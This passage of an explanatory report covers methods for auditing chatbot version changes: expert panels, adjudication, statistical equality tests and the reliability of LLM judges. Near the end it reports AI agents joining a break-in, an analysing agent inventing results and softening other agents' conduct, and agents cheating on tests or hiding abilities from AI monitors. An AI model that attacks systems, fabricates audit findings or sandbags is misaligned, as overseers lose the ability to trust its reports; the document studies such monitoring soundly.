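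Far fewer experts are needed when they agree more to begin with. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.53 for one school counselling expert and 0.82 for the average of four, based on the same ratings. This is exactly what the formula predicts, but it isn't independent evidence for the formula, because the panel figure is usually calculated in an equivalent way. If only one expert judges each pair in an audit, the single-expert figure is the relevant one.

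Comparing a trainee with a panel average can also make the trainee look better than they are. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) notes that someone can agree more with the average of two experts than the experts agree with each other, because averaging removes some of each expert's quirks. A trainee who does so isn't necessarily a better judge than the experts.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If every psychiatrist is too lenient, the average will be too lenient however many join the panel. A majority vote on "same" or "different" has the same weakness. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. But if a dropped receipt rule is so easy to overlook that each expert catches it only 40% of the time, a majority of three will catch it 35% of the time, and a majority of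 eleven only 25%. Likewise, more raters with the same training might well have missed the myth about skin thickness that Med-PaLM 2 repeated.

### Discussion without pressure to agree

Experts can correct each other's oversights by talking, but they may also follow whoever speaks first or has the most senior title. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) tries to get the benefit of discussion without that pressure. It has four main steps:

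1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss their reasons and clear up ambiguous wording.
3. Each expert privately revises their estimates.
4. The facilitator averages the revised estimates, so nobody has to agree with the group.

*Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a workshop on the spread of an oyster parasite. The organisers divided the 18 experts into two groups because they believed discussion is most efficient with fewer than ten people.

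*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites evidence that sharing information improves forecasts made this way, and notes that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the protocol has helped experts predict which research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. This is encouraging for auditors because whether a finding holds up is a yes-or-no question. But the protocol's developers wrote the second paper, and good predictions from the whole procedure can't show how much the private revision contributed.

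### Giving better experts more weight

IDEA can count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke instead proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, which they answer first and whose answers only the researchers know. For each quantity, the experts give a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts earn weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. Experts whose ranges miss the truth too often get no weight.

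Researchers disagree about whether weighting experts this way beats a plain average. Weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair test needs other questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, ran such a test by leaving out questions one at a time, and found no consistent advantage for weighting. Cooke objected that this procedure was biased against weighting. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, which the test then uses to predict the answer to the same question.

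Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, set the experts' weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting beat the plain average in 26 of 33 studies, on a measure that rewarded both accuracy and narrow ranges. The weighted combination won because its ranges were much narrower, but the plain average was better at including the truth as often as it should. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false certainty could reasonably prefer the plain average.

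### Adapting both methods to "same" or "different"

Cooke designed his method for uncertain quantities, and researchers have used IDEA mostly for quantities and probabilities. An expert can't give a range for a same-or-different verdict, so they would instead estimate the probability that a pair is different under the written criteria. If three experts estimate 20%, 30% and 80%, the average is about 43%.

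The audit team must then choose the probability above which it will flag a pair, based on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a difference does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag every pair above 10%. At exactly 10%, the expected harm is the same whether or not the team flags the pair (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). A team worried about wasted staff time might flag only pairs above 50%.

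Averaging makes little sense, however, when one expert has read more carefully than the others. If the expert who said 80% noticed that answer C gives 14 days, the others can check the text and change their minds. Discussion probably helps more than averaging with such differences. But discussing 500 pairs for five minutes each would take three experts a total of 125 hours, so they should discuss only the pairs they disagree about.

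To adapt Cooke's method, the team would replace the calibration questions with known-answer pairs and base the weights on hits and false alarms. In the simplest case, experts' errors are independent and each expert is equally good at recognising pairs that are basically the same and pairs that aren't. The best weight for an expert with accuracy a is then ln(a / (1 − a)). An expert with 95% accuracy gets a weight of 2.94 and one with 80% accuracy gets 1.39, so the first would outvote two experts of the second kind.

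A short test can't measure an expert's accuracy precisely enough to weight their votes by it. If one expert gets 27 of 30 known-answer pairs right and another gets 24, the difference could easily be luck. Equal votes are safer unless the gap is large and the test is long. Dropping an expert who clearly does badly, as Badawi and colleagues did, is a crude form of weighting that may be good enough. For verdicts on tone, even a long test would mostly measure whether experts share the taste of the person who wrote the answers.

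### Adjudication and honest disagreement

When two experts disagree about a pair, an adjudicator should find out why before deciding who is right. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), four trained psychology students flagged when chatbots told a user with worsening delusions to stop the conversation and seek professional help. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.17) because the students differed over whether a suggestion to get treatment was enough to count.

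The researchers settled this through an adjudicator rather than a vote. They wrote two definitions, one for any recommendation of professional mental health help and one for explicit advice to use the chatbot less or not at all, and the adjudicator judged every flagged response again. A second person independently judged a random 20% of these and agreed with the adjudicator on 83.7% under the first definition and 95.3% under the second. The second person was stricter in every disagreement, so the two applied slightly different cut-offs even with clear definitions. Because the adjudicator looked only at flagged responses, this process couldn't catch any that all four students had missed.

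Bentley and colleagues used a majority vote instead. Their three clinicians split two to one on 113 of 450 ratings, and the panel's psychologist dissented in only seven of those, so giving the psychologist the deciding vote would have changed little. But the majority verdicts don't show that in the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

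In the returns audit, the right response depends on why the experts disagreed. If one expert overlooked the 14 days, the adjudicator corrects the verdict. If both noticed a difference that the criteria don't cover, the team adds a rule and rechecks the earlier pairs.

Sometimes the experts agree on what the answers say and what the criteria mean, but hold different professional standards, like the psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI. The adjudicator then has no mistake to correct. A majority vote would only reflect who was on the panel, since two physicians will outvote one health equity expert.

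The auditors should report such a disagreement and give the count under each standard. For example, 40 pairs might differ in their treatment of patients by the equity experts' standard and 12 by the physicians'. A regulator that needs a single answer can then choose one of the standards. Auditors should investigate a disagreement before reporting it this way, because it may have arisen only because an expert overlooked a detail, such as a deadline.

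### A routine for 500 pairs

Suppose the shop wants an audit of 500 pairs of old and new chatbot answers, and the auditors already have written criteria. The team has two experts, an adjudicator and a coordinator. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point, but no study has established the best ones.

1. **Make known-answer pairs.** The coordinator prepares 100 pairs from questions outside the audit. Half contain a planted change to the deadline, the receipt rule or the excluded goods, and half are harmless rewordings. Anyone who helps write them must not judge them. The organisers of the oyster workshop applied the same rule to two experts who had helped write its calibration questions.
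2. **Train.** Both experts judge 40 of the known-answer pairs and learn the right answer after each one.
3. **Judge everything twice.** The coordinator hides the other 60 known-answer pairs among the 500 real ones and removes any sign of which answer is new. The experts work separately, in five batches of 112 pairs. For each pair they record a verdict, the deciding words and their confidence.
4. **Check each batch.** Every batch contains six planted differences. If an expert misses three or more, the coordinator pauses the work, retrains the expert and has them judge the batch again. An expert who normally catches 90% would fail this check by bad luck less than 2% of the time.
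5. **Repeat some pairs.** A few days later, each expert unknowingly judges 50 of the real pairs again, 25 that they called different and 25 that they called the same. A random selection would contain few "different" verdicts, and those are the ones that lead to findings.
6. **Adjudicate.** The adjudicator judges every pair that at least one expert flagged, mixed with 100 random pairs that both called the same. The adjudicator sees the experts' verdicts and reasons only after writing down a verdict.

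If 25 of the 500 pairs truly differ, and each expert catches 90% of the differences, wrongly flags 10% of the equivalent pairs and makes independent mistakes, the verdicts would come out roughly like this:

| | Truly different | Equivalent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts say "different" | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| The experts disagree | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Both experts say "same" | 0 | 385 | 385 |

One expert alone would have missed two or three differences and raised nearly 50 false alarms. Two experts give the adjudicator 115 flagged pairs, of which both flagged 25 and only one flagged the other 90. The adjudicator should check all 115, because about a fifth of the 25 pairs that both experts flagged are false alarms.

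The zero in the bottom row depends on the experts making mistakes independently. If both tend to overlook a missing receipt rule, the 385 pairs will include some real differences. The adjudicator therefore also reads 100 of those pairs. Even if the adjudicator finds no differences in the 100, as many as nine could remain among the 385, at 95% confidence. An adjudicator who tends to overlook the same things as the experts would miss these differences too, so it helps to choose one with a different background, such as someone who has handled customer complaints.

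At 30 seconds a pair, each expert spends about five hours on 610 verdicts, not counting training. The adjudicator needs about seven hours at two minutes a pair. The known-answer pairs take each expert only half an hour, but they are the only direct measure of accuracy. The measure is rough because each expert judges just 30 planted differences.

The auditors leave the planted differences out of the final count and publish that count with the results on known-answer pairs and hidden repeats. If the adjudicator confirms 23 differences and the experts still disagree about two more pairs because they hold different standards, the auditors report 23 and describe the two disputed pairs separately, with each side's reasons.

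## Comparing behaviours across many outputs, and using automated judges

An audit of 500 pairs can show how many of the new version's answers differ from the old version's. But the old version's answers to the same question may differ from one another just as often, so that count doesn't prove that the chatbot's behaviour has changed.

How much a model's answers vary depends on the model and the question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, asked a Llama model four times which shop to try first for a leather wallet. It answered "Amazon" every time. After they trained it to give more varied answers, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again, for different reasons. Five of the six possible pairs of these answers name different shops. An auditor who saw one of those five pairs and believed the answers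 came from two versions of the model would probably conclude that it had changed.

### Comparing each version with itself

Auditors therefore need to know how often two answers from the same version differ and how often an answer from the old version differs from one from the new version. Only the gap between these rates is evidence of a change.

The same-version pairs should come from both versions. Suppose the old chatbot gives customers 30 days half the time and 14 days the other half, while the new one always says 14:

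| Pair | Share with different deadlines |
|---|---|
| Old and old | 50% |
| New and new | 0% |
| Old and new | 50% |

An auditor who left out the new-and-new pairs would find 50% both times and see no change. But the two same-version rates average 25%, so the real gap is 25 points.

If experts don't know whether they are judging a same-version or a cross-version pair, their false alarms raise the rate of reported differences for both kinds and largely cancel out when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. But their mistakes still shrink the gap. For example, suppose 20% of same-version pairs and 30% of cross-version pairs truly differ. An expert who flags 90% of truly different pairs and 20% of equivalent ones will flag 34% of the same-version pairs and 41% of the cross-version pairs, so a gap of ten percentage points looks like seven.

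### How many pairs it takes

Say experts judge 200 same-version pairs, half from each version, and 200 cross-version pairs. They call 30% of the first group different and 36% of the second. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, using the overall rate of 33%:

z = (0.36 − 0.30) / √(0.33 × 0.67 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.3

By convention, researchers claim a difference only when z reaches 1.96. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +15 points, so the data neither establish a change nor rule one out.

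To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of six points, the auditor needs this many pairs of each kind:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 0.06² ≈ 960

At 30 seconds a pair, one expert would need 16 hours to judge all 1,920.

Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs that share a question aren't, because some questions have one obvious answer while others get a different answer every time. If the 200 pairs of one kind come from 40 questions, with five pairs each, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 pairs contain about as much information as 91 independent ones (200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3)). Reusing answers creates a similar problem, because ten answers to one question make 45 pairs and each answer appears in nine of them.

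An auditor with few questions can use each one for both kinds of pair, calculate the gap for each question, and base the test on those gaps. This also stops a few unusually open-ended questions from inflating only one of the rates.

### Testing for a change without human readers

A statistical test can compare two sets of outputs without anyone reading them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one for customers who rent access to a model and want to know whether the provider has quietly altered it, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save money. It works in five steps:

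1. Choose the prompts. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used sets of 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, for the model to continue.
2. Collect two sets of answers with the same settings, about ten per prompt. One set comes from a trusted copy of the model and the other from the provider.
3. Score the similarity of every two answers to the same prompt. The most effective score counted the positions at which both answers had the same character or word fragment.
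4. Calculate the distance between the sets. Add the average similarity within one set to the average within the other, then subtract twice the average similarity between the sets.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two sets at random, recalculate the distance, and repeat many times. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the sets probably come from different distributions.

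Like the expert verdicts above, the distance in step 4 compares similarity between models with similarity within each model. If step 3 scored 1 for matching deadlines and 0 for different ones, the chatbot that switched to always saying 14 days would be at a distance of 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 from the old one, twice the 25-point gap.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect models that had been compressed or watermarked. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. They had set the test so that they would expect fewer than one flag by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

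A pass is weaker evidence. Together AI had disclosed that it compressed models, but all its services passed, perhaps because the compression was too slight to detect or within the range the test allowed. (Liang co-founded Together AI, though he and his colleagues say they didn't share the results with any provider before publication.)

*DiFR* (2025) describes a newer method by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. The auditor typically generates 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model and ranks the provider's answer among them, using the probabilities the trusted copy assigns. If the models match, every rank is equally likely, so ranks clustered at either end suggest a substitution. The auditor can easily get these probabilities if the model's weights are published, but needs the developer's help if the model is closed.

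### Whether the difference matters

These tests can show that two models' outputs follow different distributions, but not whether the difference matters, and the distances they compute are a poor indicator of that.

Answer A, "Return it within 30 days with a receipt", has 40 characters, counting the full stop at the end. Answer C, which says 14 days, matches it at 38 of those 40 positions. Adding "Hi!" to the start of A leaves only two matches, because the greeting and the space after it move every later character along by four places. If the chatbot always repeated the same sentence, the test would detect either change, but it would score the greeting as a much bigger change than the shorter deadline.

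Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch with coding problems, where they could check the answers automatically. Differences in accuracy between two services accounted for only about 39% of the variation in distance. Some pairs were far apart even though both solved fewer than 10% of the problems. For instance, one service wrote incorrect code, while a compressed model produced strings of exclamation marks.

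The test may add little when a company announces a new version, because almost any retraining changes the distribution of a model's outputs. Gao and colleagues briefly retrained a model on 1,000 examples of code and could usually detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia passages. After an announced update, the auditor already knows that the distributions differ and needs experts to say which differences matter. The test is more useful for detecting unannounced changes.

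Experts can also build their criteria into the test. If only deadlines matter, a program can extract the deadline from every answer for the auditor to compare. The result will be easier to interpret, but the test will miss other differences, such as a new rule about receipts.

### Whether LLM judges agree with themselves

Reading 1,920 pairs is tedious for a person, but an LLM judge, a language model asked to give the verdict, can do it easily. LLM judges also matched teachers' odd-one-out choices better than other automated measures did. But because they are language models, they can give different verdicts on the same pair.

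In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models as judges three times on the same items with identical instructions. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with an article. In the other, they chose the better of two conversations or called a tie.

| Judge | Alpha across runs, summaries | Alpha across runs, conversations | Accuracy on summaries, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, randomness off |
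|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

(Accuracy here is the average of the rates for consistent and inconsistent summaries, with human labels as the standard.)

Even Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of conversations. Two of its runs picked at random would therefore agree at most about 74% of the time. An audit team could rerun such a judge until the total suited them, so they should fix the number of runs beforehand.

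Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by one to three points. Turning off the randomness makes a judge perfectly repeatable but did not improve accuracy, which was slightly lower than in an average run. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this setting hurts performance, but their evidence is weak, since each drop was no larger than about one standard deviation of the differences between ordinary runs.

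The comparison with people is incomplete because nobody asked the human judges to judge the same conversation twice. Different people judging the conversations reached an alpha of 0.48 with one another, lower than Qwen 3's alpha with itself. Haldar and Hockenmaier did not test the leading commercial models, and their three judges are now old. Newer judges may well be more consistent, and an auditor can check by running one three times on the same items. Neither task involved judging whether two AI outputs were basically the same, although checking a summary against an article comes fairly close.

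### When people see the machine's answer first

A common compromise is to have the machine suggest a verdict and a person approve it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*) tested how suggestions affect human judgements in a pre-registered experiment with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations.

In the main part of the experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". One group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Five people in each group judged each excerpt, and a label counted as the group's verdict if at least three of them chose it.

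| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the group also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the group's labels (F1, maximum 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

(The 0.79 comes from the group that saw plain text.)

People who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster, although they spent some of their extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how many they accepted. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. The groups applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts without suggestions and to 19 when GPT-4's labels appeared as text.

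Schroeder and colleagues can't say whether the suggestions made the labels worse, because the excerpts had no correct answers. GPT-4 may sometimes have pointed out a theme that people had overlooked. But labels made with its help can't serve as an independent check on GPT-4, and its score rose by 0.32 even though the model hadn't improved. The suggestions also raise agreement between people, whether or not the suggestions are right.

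This evidence about auditors is indirect, because the workers weren't experts and were labelling themes, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists may be less easily swayed. An auditor can also check the numbers if the suggested label is "same" but the two outputs give different deadlines, whereas a suggestion about condescension is harder to resist.

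### More transcripts than anyone could read

Sometimes there is too much material for people to judge first. The three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of word fragments long. One person reading at an ordinary speed would need more than 50 hours to get through a million fragments.

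For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, look for particular behaviours and pick out passages for people to inspect. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers tried to spot-check it, but single messages were hard to understand without the surrounding context, and they often had to accept the agents' conclusions.

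In one of the mistakes they caught, an agent compared two sets of transcripts and reported a number of differences that it had made up. Another agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so their summaries could make its behaviour sound more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents involved in the break-in. METR found no case of the model lying in the analysis but wasn't confident of detecting one.

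The researchers could measure errors where they knew the right answers. Because the transcripts didn't record when each action took place, the agents built a method to estimate the times. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The researchers had no such check for an agent's account of why another agent had joined the attack. METR believes a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that people couldn't have finished the investigation in the time available without AI.

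Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how often AI readers are wrong by having several models examine transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled for misbehaviour. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of the transcripts without misbehaviour, the best models caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a test and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Catching more cases required accepting more false alarms.

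Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not for finding nearly every case. Suppose a model with those rates flags 8% of 10,000 transcripts for hidden abilities. The auditor can estimate the true share from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

(8% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 4%

That figure is useful even though 480 of the 800 flags would be false and the model would have missed 80 of the 400 real cases. The estimate is only as accurate as the two rates, which may be different in a new audit. Researchers typically created the hidden-ability cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from the transcript, and natural cases may be harder to spot. The models also judged single transcripts, so their error rates can't be applied directly to same-or-different verdicts.

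### Who should judge first

If experts can read every pair, they should record their verdicts before seeing the LLM judge's. The LLM judge works separately, and an adjudicator examines the pairs where its verdicts differ from the experts'. Tallam, in Hindustan Times, advises organisations buying AI systems to ask whether reviewers judged the raw responses independently or started from a model's suggestions.

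Experts can still use the machine's verdict after giving their own, as long as the record shows both their first verdict and any change. The machine may catch something a tired expert missed, such as a changed deadline. It should also quote the words that differ, so that the expert can check in seconds whether the difference is real. Nobody seems to have tested this order with experts comparing AI outputs, so the case for it rests on what happened to the online workers and on similar precautions in forensic science.

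With 5,000 pairs, the automated judge may have to read them all first, but the experts still don't need to see its verdicts. Suppose it labels 300 pairs different and 4,700 the same. A colleague mixes the 300 flagged pairs with 300 chosen at random from the rest, removes the verdicts, and gives all 600 to the experts. If the experts find real differences in three of the 300 unflagged pairs, the automated judge probably missed about 47 of the 4,700, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 136.
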